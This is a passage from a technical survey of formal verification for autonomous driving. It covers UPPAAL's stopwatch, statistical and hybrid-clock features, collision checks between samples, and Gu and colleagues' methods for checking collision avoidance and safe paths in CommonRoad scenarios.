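*Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* builds on the same kind of reasoning, using KeYmaera to prove a general class of controllers safe and then showing that a more detailed design stays within that class. Tulcan and colleagues mention differential Floyd–Hoare logic, which descends from the logic behind KeYmaera and which researchers have adapted to rules for responsible driving.

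Finding the invariant is the hard part. One task in the 2026 competition was to bound the sum of three chemical concentrations. The sum never changes, and KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor, proved this in 0.2 s for all parameter values. The numerical tools took between 25 and 6,432 s for each set of values. For the coupled oscillators, nobody had an invariant this simple. KeYmaera X needed 54 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 of the required 7 time units, and only for a simplified model.

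Some tools search for invariants automatically. PRoTECT looks for a barrier certificate, a polynomial whose value separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It found one for the enzyme model in 4.4 s, proving the model safe for unlimited time, although the task required only 20 time units. But it handles only polynomials, which rules out the cosine in the equations of a turning car.

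### Whether model checkers can verify hybrid automata exhaustively

Gu (2024) writes in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* that "there is no model checker that supports exhaustive verification of hybrid automata". Gu's reason is that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general.

This claim is correct if exhaustive verification means a procedure that always halts with the right answer for every hybrid automaton. The claim also fairly describes UPPAAL's symbolic engine. Gu wanted UPPAAL to compute a safe driving strategy, whereas CORA and similar tools mostly check existing controllers.

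That statement is too strong if it applies to all model checkers, because a tool can still cover every run of a particular hybrid automaton. CORA did this for the platoon, with every permitted timing of the radio failures and no time limit. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, make the narrower claim that most problems about hybrid automata are undecidable in general. Their method divides time into intervals and records whether a condition holds throughout each interval, only at its beginning, only at its end or not at all. It can prove properties of continuous motion, including the motion between samples, provided that no condition changes more than once within an interval.

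These tools are not guaranteed to reach a verdict. If the obstacle is at exactly 18 m, where the braking car just stops in time, every enclosure with a positive margin extends past the obstacle's front surface, so no time step is short enough to prove the car safe.

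## 2008 onward: stopwatches, statistical checking and hybrid clocks in UPPAAL

UPPAAL's zones describe clocks that all advance at rate one, which rules out a car's speed and position. Since 2008 the developers have gradually allowed other kinds of motion in its models. UPPAAL's changelog gives these dates:

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| February 2008 | stopwatches |
| July 2011 | statistical model checking |
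| February 2012 | differential equations, for statistical checking only |
| May 2012 | sine and cosine, which the equations of a turning car need |
| August 2013 | floating-point variables, with the type `double` |
| July 2014 | hybrid clocks |

The symbolic engine can handle stopwatches, with some loss of precision, while differential equations need simulation.

### What a stopwatch adds

A modeller stops clock x in a location by writing `x' == 0` in the location's invariant. This can model software on a car's computer, where an urgent task can interrupt another, which resumes later.

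In *The Impressive Power of Stopwatches*, Cassez and Larsen (2000) proved that timed automata gain the full power of linear hybrid automata when their clocks can be halted. In a linear hybrid automaton, each variable's rate lies between constant bounds, and guards may compare weighted sums of variables. The proof also needs unobservable delays, which are periods that don't count towards the time of a run.

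Suppose a variable x should grow at rate 3 while the automaton is in some location. A stopwatch can only run at rate 0 or 1, so the automaton makes up the difference afterwards:

1. While the automaton is in the location, it halts x and measures the length of the stay with a clock t.
2. On leaving, it halts t and starts an unobservable delay. It lets x run until another clock, v, has counted from zero to t.
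3. It resets v and repeats the delay twice.

After a stay of 4 time units, x has grown by 12. If the rate can be anywhere from 3 to 5, the automaton adds two more delays, each of which it can end early, and x then grows by 12 to 20.

The translation turns a linear hybrid automaton with k variables into an automaton with at most 3k + 3 stopwatches and preserves the answer to every reachability question. Cassez and Larsen conclude that reachability is undecidable for linear hybrid automata because of the ability to stop time. Before applying the translation to the braking car, the modeller would have to replace the car's changing speed with constant bounds.

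### Why the answer may be "maybe"

To handle stopwatches, the zone search only has to change its delay operation so that halted clocks keep their values. But stopwatches create relationships among three or more clocks, which a difference bound matrix can't store.

Løvengreen (2024), in *Stopwatches in UPPAAL*, a course note from the Technical University of Denmark, describes a task that needs 10 time units of work and stops for exactly 2 units at some unknown moment. The task always takes 12 units in total, but UPPAAL can verify neither the lower nor the upper bound on this time.

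The zones show why. Let x be a stopwatch for the work done, z the total time, and p the length of the pause so far. During the pause, z − x = p, which involves three clocks. The matrix can't store this equation. When the pause ends at p = 2, the matrix records only that x is between 0 and 10, z is between 2 and 12, and z is at least x. Two of the impossible states in this zone are:

- x = 10 and z = 10, from which the task finishes after 10 units;
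- x = 0 and z = 12, from which it finishes after 22 units.

The search can therefore prove only that the task takes between 10 and 22 units. If an engineer asks whether the task can finish in less than 12, the search finds a run that does, but the run may be spurious, so UPPAAL reports that the property is "maybe satisfied".

The problem does not arise in Løvengreen's second example, where the task stops at a known time for a varying period. If the pause begins at x = 4 and lasts 1 to 3 units, x stays at 4 during the pause, so bounds on pairs of clocks are enough. UPPAAL can then prove that the task takes 11 to 13 units.

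Cassez and Larsen used an early stopwatch version of UPPAAL to analyse several translated hybrid automata, including a water tank whose level rises at 1 cm per second and falls at 2 cm per second. They found the loss of precision acceptable in these examples but warned that it could be too great in others.

### Replacing free choices with random ones

A timed automaton says which delays and edges are possible, but not how likely they are. To simulate it, the tool needs probabilities. David, Larsen and colleagues (2015), in *Uppaal SMC Tutorial*, describe how UPPAAL supplies them:

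- If several edges are possible at the same moment, the tool chooses one at random. The modeller can give the edges different weights.
- If an invariant limits how long an automaton can wait, every permitted delay is equally likely.
- If there is no limit, the delay follows an exponential distribution, with a rate that the modeller sets.
- In a network, each automaton draws its own delay, and the one with the shortest delay moves first.

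For example, if automaton A waits up to 1 time unit and B up to 2, A moves first with probability 0.75.

These rules can introduce assumptions the modeller didn't intend. In the braking-car model, an obstacle can appear at any moment in Cruise. The invariant x ≤ 5 limits the wait, so the tool draws a delay between 0 and 5, and an obstacle always appears before the first sample. To make obstacles rarer, the modeller would have to put them in a separate automaton with an exponential delay.

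With the default rules, the car's response time averages 4.5 time units. It exceeds 7.9 units in 1 of 2,000 runs, and the probability that it equals exactly 8, the maximum found by the symbolic search, is zero. If the obstacle is 17.9 m away when it appears, the car can hit it, but a few hundred simulations will probably not include a collision.

UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* defines `Pr[<=100](<> p)` as a query that estimates the probability that a run reaches a state where p holds within 100 time units. `Pr[<=100]([] p)` estimates the probability that p holds throughout that time, and a `simulate` query records the values of chosen variables during a run. Each query needs a limit on time, the value of a chosen clock or the number of steps, so an estimate for 100 time units doesn't cover a collision at 101.

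The tool also has to solve differential equations in small steps. According to the *Options Menu*, most 4.1 versions used Euler's method with a fixed step, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. With steps of 0.1 s, this method calculates that the braking car stops in 10.5 m instead of 10 m, and that a car accelerating from rest to 10 m/s at the same rate travels 9.5 m instead of 10 m. Version 5.0 uses a more accurate method that adjusts the step to meet a chosen error bound. The reachability tools in the previous section enclose the true motion, but neither of these methods does.

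### How many runs an estimate needs

The estimated probability is the share of runs in which the property holds. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound says how far this share is likely to be from the true probability. For N independent runs, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep that chance below α, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, α = 0.05) requires ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An error bound of 0.05 requires 738 runs, and a bound of 0.001 requires about 1.8 million.

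The formula doesn't include the number of cars or locations. A larger model makes each run slower, but there is no state explosion. This is the main attraction of statistical checking for models on which an exhaustive search can't finish.

David and colleagues consider the bound too conservative in practice. Since April 2013, UPPAAL has used the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates an interval from the observed numbers of successes and failures. The tool updates the interval after each run and stops once the interval is narrower than 2ε. In the tutorial's version of the train example, ε is 0.05. The tool needed 383 runs for a train that reached the bridge within 100 time units in about half of them. For another train, which reached it in every run, the tool needed only 36 runs to put the probability between 0.90 and 1.

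If an engineer only needs to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold, UPPAAL can test that directly, which usually takes fewer runs than estimating the probability.

### What a series of runs without failures shows

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/N, which gives the following limits:

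| Runs, all without a failure | Failure probability ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% |
| 2,000 | above 0.15% |
| 18,445 | above 0.016% |
| 3 million | above 0.0001% |

No number of runs can show that the probability of a collision is zero. A symbolic search must establish even more to prove `A[] not collision`, since a collision can be possible and still have probability zero. The limits also apply only to the probabilities in the model. If the model makes sudden braking too rare, more runs will only estimate the wrong probability more precisely.

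### A platoon on asphalt and ice

In *Statistical Model Checking of a Dynamic Vehicle Platoon* (2026), Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues applied these methods to a leader and three followers. The differential equations include engine torque, wheel slip and tyre-road friction. In each simulated drive of 300 s, the followers join one after another, and the first follower leaves after 60 s. The leader switches at random times between speeding up, holding its speed and slowing down.

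Bernardeschi and colleagues varied the road surface, the target distance between vehicles and the maximum torque, and set the confidence level to 97%. On dry asphalt, with a target distance of 15 m and a maximum torque of 900 Nm, none of 138 runs had a collision. The tool stopped there because the confidence interval for the probability of a collision-free drive had narrowed to between 0.97 and 1, which is still compatible with a collision in about 1 of 33 drives.

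On ice, with the same target distance and a limit of 300 Nm, only 459 of 1,271 runs were free of collisions. Most collisions were between the second and third followers. With a target distance of 10 m and a limit of 100 Nm, the platoon passed the safety check on ice at the chosen confidence level. But such a low limit makes the vehicles slow to respond. Even on dry asphalt, with a target of 20 m, the largest gap behind the leader averaged 4.3 times the target.

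The estimates cover only mild driving. The leader never aims to decelerate at more than 0.25 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² for the braking car, and messages between vehicles arrive instantly. The 138 runs without a collision therefore provide no evidence about emergency stops or lost messages.

UPPAAL can't search this model exhaustively because its vehicles follow differential equations. The followers' equations are nonlinear, while the platoon verified with CORA had only linear ones.

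### Hybrid clocks

A model with differential equations may still have a controller that a symbolic search could check. Hybrid clocks let the statistical and symbolic engines use the same model. A modeller declares one with `hybrid clock d;` and gives it a rate in each location. The statistical engine follows the rate, while the symbolic engine ignores the clock.

The release note of July 2014 adds that hybrid clocks "may not be active". A clock is active if the model may still test its current value before resetting it. Gu states the rule more concretely: guards and invariants may not use hybrid clocks, because their values must not change the model's behaviour. (A rate such as `d' == -v` appears in the invariant field, but doesn't limit how long the automaton can stay.)

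The rule makes it safe to ignore these clocks. If no guard, invariant or assignment to another variable depends on a hybrid clock, removing the clock doesn't change which edges the automaton can take or when. A symbolic result about the remaining clocks and integers is therefore also correct for the full model.

Gu uses hybrid clocks for moving obstacles that follow a fixed path, where they work well. They are unsuitable for an ego vehicle whose controller reacts to the vehicle's position, so Gu's controller works with integer values instead.

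### A verified car that hits the obstacle

A small model shows what can go wrong. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from 20 m away at 1 m per time unit, which is again 10 m/s. The hybrid clocks d and v hold the true distance and the car's speed, and x is an ordinary clock. The integer `gap` is the controller's own record of the distance and also starts at 20.

| Location | Invariant | Edges | True motion |
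|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | x ≤ 5 | at x = 5: subtract 5 from `gap` and reset x; stay in Drive if `gap` is still above 10, otherwise go to React | d' = −v, v' = 0 |
| React | x ≤ 3 | from x = 1 on: reset x, go to Brake | d' = −v, v' = 0 |
| Brake | x ≤ 20 | at x = 20: subtract 10 from `gap`, go to Stopped | d' = −v, v' = −0.05 |
| Stopped | none | none | d' = 0, v' = 0 |

The controller's record falls from 20 to 15 and then to 10, when the controller decides to brake. It falls to 0 when the car stops. The safety query `A[] gap >= 0` therefore returns yes.

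The true distance is also 10 m when the controller decides to brake, but the car travels another 1 to 3 m before the brakes engage and then needs 10 m to stop. In every run of the query `simulate[<=40]{d, gap}`, d ends between −1 and −3, which means the car has hit the obstacle.

Both engines are correct about the variables they use. However, `gap` leaves out the distance the car covers during the response time, and the symbolic engine can't detect this mistake because it ignores d. If the modeller subtracts 13 instead of 10 when the car stops, `gap` ends at −3 and the safety query correctly returns no.

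Gu recommends checking for such discrepancies before running any symbolic query. A statistical query can estimate the probability that a hybrid clock and its integer copy differ by more than a chosen threshold. In this model, a check in Stopped with a threshold of 0.5 m would find a discrepancy in every run. A statistical check could easily miss a discrepancy that arises in only 1 of 10,000 runs.

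### Whether `double` variables block a symbolic search

The sources disagree about floating-point variables. Gu writes that UPPAAL doesn't allow symbolic analysis of models that contain them. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the symbolic engine ignores their values, "which can lead to unexpected results". The July 2014 release note also says that the engine ignores them.

The difference matters for safety because an engineer knows something is wrong when the tool rejects a query, but still gets a verdict when it ignores a variable. If a `double` stores the car's speed, for instance, the engine could treat a slow car and a fast car in the same location as the same state and never explore what the fast one does.

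Gu's own model suggests that UPPAAL doesn't ban `double` variables from all models used for symbolic queries. One of the model's functions converts integers to `double` variables, calculates with them and converts the results back, and UPPAAL still runs symbolic queries on the model. These variables exist only while the function runs, so the engine doesn't have to store them in a state. It is safest to assume that the symbolic search leaves out any `double` outside such a function, even if the tool gives no warning.

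### A fault that simulation almost missed

Statistical checking has the opposite weakness because it includes the motion but can miss rare events. Dolog and colleagues compared the two engines on a network that carries urgent messages at scheduled times alongside ordinary traffic. An ordinary message that starts just before an urgent one is due can delay it. The schedule therefore includes a guard band, a period before each urgent message in which no ordinary message may start.

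The longest ordinary message takes 8 time units, and an urgent message must arrive within 48. The symbolic engine found the longest possible delivery time, and the statistical engine estimated the probability of at least one late message in ten cycles of the schedule:

| Guard band | Longest delivery time | Estimated probability of a late message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 52 | 0.16 |
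| 7 | 49 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 48 | 0 |

With a guard band of 7, an urgent message can arrive one time unit late. The exhaustive search found this fault in 0.5 s, and it occurred in 3 of 2,000 simulated runs. If its true probability is 3 in 2,000, 138 runs, which were enough for the platoon on asphalt, would miss it about 81% of the time.

Some faults occur only at a single instant. In a protocol that keeps two processes from using a resource at the same time, changing one comparison from > to ≥ introduces an error that occurs only when a clock equals exactly 2. The symbolic engine found it in 0.007 s, but a simulation that picks delays at random will almost never hit that exact value.

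In the network study, the two engines also exposed errors made by Claude, the language model that Dolog and colleagues used to build the models. Claude predicted that when the network's clocks could be off by up to 3 units, 1 of 64 combinations of clock errors would make a message late. The statistical estimate was between 2.7% and 3.8%, above the 1.6% that Claude's prediction implied. The symbolic engine then checked each combination separately and found a second one that failed, giving 2 in 64, or 3.1%. Three statistical results were also wrong because Claude had made mistakes when adapting the model for simulation. In one case, a random event that should have occurred never did.

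## 2019 to 2024: putting nonlinear vehicle motion into the symbolic search

UPPAAL's symbolic engine ignores hybrid clocks, so the modeller has to store the ego vehicle's position in integer variables and update them at discrete times, usually once per sampling period. The search then covers every run of this discrete model but checks for collisions only at the samples.

### Collisions between samples

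Suppose a car 4.5 m long drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 4 m long, and the model updates the car's position every 0.5 s. The car moves 10 m between updates, but it overlaps the obstacle for only 8.5 m of travel, the combined length of the two. If one update puts the front bumper 0.5 m before the near side of the obstacle, the next puts it 9.5 m past that side, and the model has no state in which the two overlap. The model checker then returns yes for `A[] not collision`, even though the car has driven through the obstacle.

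Enlarging the obstacle by 5 m on each side ensures that the check catches collisions between samples. Every moment is within 0.25 s of a sample, and the car travels at most 5 m in that time. So if the car touches the real obstacle at any moment, it is within 5 m of that obstacle at the nearest sample and touches the enlarged one. In general, the margin is half the sampling period times the car's top speed, or times the sum of both top speeds if the obstacle moves too.

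A margin of 0.75 m on each side would be enough for a car that drives straight through the obstacle at constant speed, because it lengthens the overlap from 8.5 to 10 m. But a car that clips a corner of the obstacle while changing lanes may overlap with it only briefly, and the 5 m margin also covers this case.

The margin causes false alarms, since a car that stops 3 m short of the obstacle counts as having hit it. Sampling every 0.1 s shrinks the margin to 1 m, but the search must then cover five times as many samples for the same drive.

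The check can also miss a collision at a sampled instant if it simplifies the vehicles' shapes. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that converts CommonRoad traffic scenarios into UPPAAL models. Its collision function represents each vehicle as a series of circles and compares the smallest distance between two vehicles' circle centres with a chosen safety margin. If three circles cover a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, each needs a radius of about 1.17 m. The corners of two such cars can touch when the nearest centres are 2.34 m apart, so a smaller margin could miss a collision. With a margin of 2.34 m, the function reports a collision when two cars side by side are still 0.54 m apart.

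### Keeping the motion out of the symbolic search

The two-layer framework that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2019 avoids the problem by leaving continuous motion to statistical checking. The static layer plans routes and tasks on a grid, and it doesn't need the vehicle's differential equations because the routes consist of straight lines. The dynamic layer simulates the vehicle as it follows the route and meets moving obstacles.

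In 2019 the static layer was only a concept. Gu (2020) built it with timed automata in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*. The resulting tool, TAMAA, lets an engineer describe the vehicles and their surroundings in a graphical interface, then generates a model from which UPPAAL computes a plan.

The dynamic layer models the driverless wheel loader from the earlier grid study, now with differential equations for its speed, position and heading. It also models the loader's control software as three parallel processes. Each process releases its output only after its execution time has passed, so the loader acts on slightly old data. The loader avoids moving obstacles with the grid study's dipole flow field algorithm, which computes forces by treating moving objects like magnets.

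Gu and colleagues tested the model on a map of 55 by 55 units with five static obstacles, two moving obstacles on set courses and a third that appeared at random. An automaton checked at regular intervals whether the loader was within 0.8 units of an obstacle. None of the 36 runs had a collision, which puts the probability of a collision-free run between 0.9026 and 1 with 95% confidence. Collisions could therefore still occur in almost 1 of 10 runs. The automaton could also miss a collision between checks, although they chose an interval short enough that the loader hardly moves within it.

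### From a curved path to a sampled one

In 2021, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues, in *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, brought motion into the exhaustive search. They replaced the vehicle's path with a simpler one and proved conditions under which safety on the simple path implies safety on the real one. The state of a vehicle or a moving obstacle consists of its position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of turning. The proof uses three kinds of trajectory:

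- **The continuous trajectory** is the real path. Position, velocity and heading change continuously, while commands such as "brake" or "turn clockwise" change the acceleration and the rate of turning instantly.
- **The reference trajectory** is what the vehicle tries to follow. It consists of straight lines between waypoints, and the heading jumps at each waypoint. No real vehicle can follow it exactly, because none can turn on the spot while moving.
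- **The discrete-time trajectory** records the reference trajectory once every sampling period ε. With velocity v and acceleration a, each step adds (v + aε/2)ε to the position, which is exact for constant acceleration along a straight line. If a step would pass a waypoint, the vehicle waits there until the next sample.

The tracking error is the distance between the real path and the reference path. Gu and colleagues assume that this error has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity used to show that the error cannot grow without limit. Chuchu Fan, Kristina Miller and Sayan Mitra proved in 2020 that when such a function exists, the real path stays within a known distance of the reference, and Gu and colleagues take that distance as given.

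For moving obstacles, the check compares the obstacle with the safety-critical segment instead of comparing positions at a single moment. This segment is the stretch of route that the vehicle covers from T seconds before the present to T seconds after, where the engineer has to choose T. An obstacle that crosses the route far ahead of the vehicle therefore doesn't count as a danger yet.

### The theorem and its proof

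Let L be the tracking-error bound of the vehicle plus that of the obstacle, and let V be the obstacles' top speed. The result, which Gu and colleagues state as two theorems, requires a sampling period of at most L/V. It also requires the following of the discrete model:

1. The route reaches a point at least L inside the goal area.
2. The route stays more than L away from every static obstacle.
3. Every sampled position of a moving obstacle is more than L from the safety-critical segment.

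The real vehicle then reaches the goal area without a collision.

The first theorem allows a collision check to use the reference path instead of the real path. The vehicle is never more than L from its reference path, so it can't touch anything farther than L from that path.

The second theorem covers the time between samples. Static obstacles are simple because the check measures the distance to the whole line between two samples, including the line's distance from the obstacle's corners. For a moving obstacle, the proof is by contradiction. If the obstacle were more than L from the route at two consecutive samples but came within L in between, it would have to cross the route, and so move more than L in one period. This is impossible because it can move at most Vε, which is no more than L.

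The vehicle's own speed does not appear in the condition because the check includes the whole stretch of route around the vehicle. With L = 1 m, the sampling period can be at most 0.5 s for a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s and 0.05 s for another car moving at 20 m/s. A 0.5 s period for that car would require an L of 10 m.

The proof has a gap, because an obstacle can come within L of the route without crossing it. Suppose L is 1 m and the route makes a right-angled turn at a waypoint. An obstacle moves in a straight line past the outside of the corner, 0.9 m from the waypoint at its closest. If it moves 1 m between samples, with the closest point halfway, both samples are 1.03 m from the waypoint. The check passes, although the obstacle came closer than 1 m between them.

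The error is limited, since an obstacle that passes the check can't come closer than about 0.87 m in this way. Requiring a distance of L + Vε/2 at the samples, here 1.5 m, would remove the error, by the same argument as for the enlarged obstacle above.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem no longer applies if the real car strays further than L, as it might on ice, and L has to be calculated separately. In *Analytical Safety Bounds for Trajectory Following Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jacumet, Rathgeber and Nenchev (2023) derive such bounds for linear controllers from the worst possible sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a sloping road. Their bounds are exact for systems with two state variables and conservative for larger ones.

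With several obstacles, Gu and colleagues define L using the smallest of the obstacles' tracking-error bounds. This is cautious for the sampling period but not for the distance. If the vehicle can stray by 0.7 m and two obstacles by 0.3 m and 0.6 m, L is 1 m, but the vehicle and the second obstacle can close a gap of 1.3 m. The definitions also treat vehicles as points, so the modeller has to add their dimensions to the margin.

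The tool also differs from the theorem in its rounding. The theorem assumes that the samples lie exactly on the reference trajectory. In a longer version of the paper, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues show that the program interface to the avoidance algorithm passes positions, speeds and headings as integers, so a modeller would also have to add the rounding error to L.

The 2021 paper notes that the two problems aren't equivalent, although its introduction describes the simplification as "without losing completeness". A real vehicle can avoid an obstacle that comes within L of its reference, but this is a collision in the model. *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) more accurately calls the discrete model a conservative over-approximation, which is true if the margin is wide enough.

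### Faults in an avoidance algorithm

Gu and colleagues applied the method to the dipole flow field algorithm. They compiled the algorithm as a C library and used UPPAAL Stratego, a version of UPPAAL that can call such libraries. Stratego ran the algorithm whenever the vehicle in the model met an obstacle. The search doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so an engineer can replace it with another one.

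To limit the number of states, the model leaves out obstacles that first appear too far away to matter. It also leaves out those that appear too close for any vehicle to avoid, so the results don't cover a pedestrian who steps out directly in front of the vehicle. Once an obstacle appears, its direction and acceleration stay fixed for several sampling periods before they can change.

The first version of the algorithm failed in every scenario. The counterexamples revealed two faults:

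- When the obstacle was slower than the vehicle, the magnetic force sometimes pulled the two together. Gu and colleagues corrected this by reversing the force before they came too close.
- When the two met head-on, the force acted only along the line between them, which led to the same livelock as in the grid study of the wheel loader. It ended when the vehicle reached the edge of the map and the obstacle hit it. The corrected vehicle turns slightly to one side.

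The corrected version gave these results:

| Scenario | Travel time | Moving obstacles | Allowed speeds | States searched for collisions | Time | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 547,617 | 2.7 s | yes |
| 2, with more waypoints | 25 | 1 | 1 | 411,747 | 1.8 s | yes |
| 3, in three phases | 85 | 1 | 1 | 3,222,290 | 15.3 s | yes |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 12,317,809 | 1 min | yes |
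| 5 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1,398,011 | 7.6 s | no |

In scenario 3, Gu and colleagues split the journey at points where the vehicle drives straight at constant speed, checked each part separately and combined the answers. Allowing three speeds instead of one increased the number of states much more than lengthening the journey did. Scenario 4 has more than 22 times as many states as scenario 1, although its journey is shorter.

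With two obstacles, the algorithm still causes collisions. A second query, `A<> controller.STOP`, checks whether every run eventually reaches the destination. The result was yes even in scenario 5, after 43.2 minutes and almost 227 million states, because the vehicle in the model keeps driving after a collision.

A "yes" in the table covers fewer situations than the theorem would allow, because the obstacle in scenarios 1 to 3 always moves at its top speed. The search did not include slower speeds, so the model under-approximates the range of obstacle speeds.

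The paper concludes that simulation or testing could not have detected these faults, but it reports no comparison that would show this. The 2019 study gives some indirect support, because its 36 simulated runs used the same kind of algorithm and had no collisions, although the map and obstacles were different.

### Decimals as scaled integers

In the 2021 model, the vehicle follows straight lines and L covers the difference from its real motion. Gu's November 2024 templates, which revise *CommonUppRoad*, compute the curved motion itself. The first version let the vehicle turn at only two rates, 0.1 in either direction. The new templates let it choose from many accelerations and turning rates, spaced finely enough to treat as continuous in practice.

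The templates store each decimal number as an integer and a fixed power of ten. With the exponent −4, for example, the integer 21200 stands for 2.12. The controller chooses an action by picking an integer between two limits. If the acceleration ranges from −5 to 5 m/s², the search has 101 choices at each decision with one decimal digit and 1,001 with two.

With four decimal places, UPPAAL's default integer range is also too small for any real road. Its largest value, 32,767, represents a position of only 3.2767 m, so the modeller has to declare a wider range.

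One timer sets two periods, one for reading the sensors and a longer one for making decisions. The statistical engine uses hybrid clocks that follow the vehicle's differential equations. The symbolic search uses integers, which a function called `sense()` updates at the end of each sensing period.

### The integration, step by step

Between converting the integers to floating-point numbers and back, the function divides the sensing period into short steps of length h and repeats the following calculation for each one:

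```
acc  := acc  + jerk * h
head := head + turn * h
v    := v    + acc * h
x    := x    + v * cos(head) * h
y    := y    + v * sin(head) * h
```

Here `jerk` is the rate at which the acceleration changes and `turn` is the rate of turning. The controller chooses both.

In this example, the car brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s², with a sensing period of 0.5 s split into five steps of 0.1 s. The last column assumes that the conversion keeps one decimal digit and drops the rest.

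| Time since braking began | Exact distance | Computed distance | Computed and stored with one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.375 m | 4.25 m | 4.2 m |
| 1.0 s | 7.5 m | 7.25 m | 7.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 9.375 m | 9.0 m | 8.9 m |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | 9.5 m | 9.4 m |

The model's car stops too early because the loop lowers the speed first and then uses the lower speed for the whole step. If the obstacle is 9.8 m away, the real car hits it, but the model's car stops in time and the safety query returns yes.

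For a car that accelerates from rest at the same rate, the loop instead overestimates the distance, returning 10.5 m rather than 10 m. In a bend, the loop places the car too far to the inside, by about 0.24 m after one second at 10 m/s and a turning rate of 0.5 radians per second.

The templates therefore approximate the motion without enclosing it. Unlike CORA and similar tools, `sense()` returns a single point with no error bound. The discrete model includes positions that the car never reaches and omits some that it does reach, so neither a yes nor a no from the search is conclusive for the hybrid automaton.

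Gu acknowledges that the function only approximates the integral, but argues that it reflects what a digital controller perceives, namely values that change once per period. The timing does match, but errors can accumulate over a drive because `sense()` starts from its own previous result, whereas a real sensor measures the car's position afresh each time. Some of UPPAAL's developers later accepted a similar compromise in *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and uses simulations to approximate the reachability results it needs.

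### The margin that would make the search sound

An engineer could repair the method by bounding each error and enlarging the obstacles by the sum. *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis* (2022) suggests the same remedy for a related design method, in which discretisation and approximation errors would add to the tracking error. For the braking car and a stationary obstacle, with an assumed tracking error of 0.3 m, the margins for one stop are:

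| Source of error | Period 0.5 s, steps of 0.1 s, one digit | Period 0.1 s, steps of 0.01 s, four digits |
|---|---|---|
| motion between samples | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| integration | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| rounding | 0.4 m | 0.002 m |
| tracking | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| total | 3.7 m | about 0.85 m |

Most of the margin comes from motion between samples, so adding digits without shortening the period would help little. The finer setting needs five times as many samples and gives each position variable a thousand times as many possible values. The tracking error depends on the car, so no model setting reduces it. Integration and rounding errors can grow over a longer drive, which would require a larger margin.

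### A safe strategy on a coarse model

Gu's templates include no such margin, but Gu tested how much the settings matter in a left turn at an intersection with other vehicles. Gu deliberately made the model coarse, with one decimal digit instead of four and a sensing period of two time units. UPPAAL then computed a strategy that, according to the symbolic search, avoids every collision. Gu ran 100 simulations under this strategy and recorded the distance to an obstacle.

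Gu compared three settings. In the first two, the distance fell below the safety threshold in some simulations even though the vehicle followed the strategy, so Gu concluded that the number of digits and the sensing period were inadequate. In the third, finer setting, the distance never fell below the threshold in any simulation, and Gu used it for the remaining experiments.

Gu defines a collision as a distance below a value TD and an unsafe situation as a distance below 3·TD. The strategy query rules out collisions, but the simulations used the larger threshold. The experiment therefore shows that the coarse settings allow dangerous driving, but a distance below 3·TD doesn't by itself prove that the symbolic verdict was wrong, because the car may still be at least TD from the obstacle.

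For the finer setting, 100 simulations without a violation rule out only a probability above about 3% per run, with 95% confidence.

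## 2024: asking whether a safe path to the goal exists

Computing a safe strategy or training a controller is wasted effort if a traffic scenario has no safe route to the goal. In November 2024, Gu proposed checking for a safe route first, with two existence queries that UPPAAL runs in a few seconds. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program drives a simulated car many times and learns to prefer the actions that earn the highest scores. This produces a driving policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation.

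The queries run on models generated by CommonUppRoad, the framework that Gu and colleagues had published earlier that year.

### Converting a traffic scenario

A CommonRoad scenario is a file with three main parts: a road network, a set of obstacles and a set of planning problems (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, 2026). The road network consists of lanelets, short stretches of lane whose left and right edges are chains of points. Each obstacle has a type, such as car or pedestrian, and a shape. Moving obstacles usually also have a list of positions, headings and speeds at successive times. A planning problem gives the ego vehicle's initial state and a goal region. CommonRoad offers almost 4,000 scenarios based on real traffic.

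CommonUppRoad reads the file and inserts its contents into prepared UPPAAL templates:

- **Lanes, static obstacles and the goal** become constants. They never change during a run, so they add nothing to the state that the search has to store.
- **The ego vehicle and moving obstacles** become automata. In the first version, one automaton keeps time with a single clock. At the end of each period it triggers the sensor reading and the choice of the next action, both of which happen instantly.
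- **Three functions** describe the current situation. `collide()` uses the circles described in the previous section, `offroad()` checks the car's corners against the lanes, and `goal()` returns true when the car is in the goal region.

The engineer only has to write Python. CommonUppRoad can also export trajectories from UPPAAL back to CommonRoad, which displays them as animations.

### Ten scenarios

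Gu and colleagues tested the conversion on ten CommonRoad scenarios of varying complexity. For each, they checked the query

`E[] !collide() && !offroad()`

in which `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and". It is true if some run of the model never has a collision and never leaves the road. UPPAAL returned yes for all ten. The slowest answer took 3,186 ms and the fastest 4 ms, and nine of the ten took less than 0.4 s. In the slowest scenario, two moving obstacles were close to the ego vehicle as it approached its goal, while in the others they were far away.

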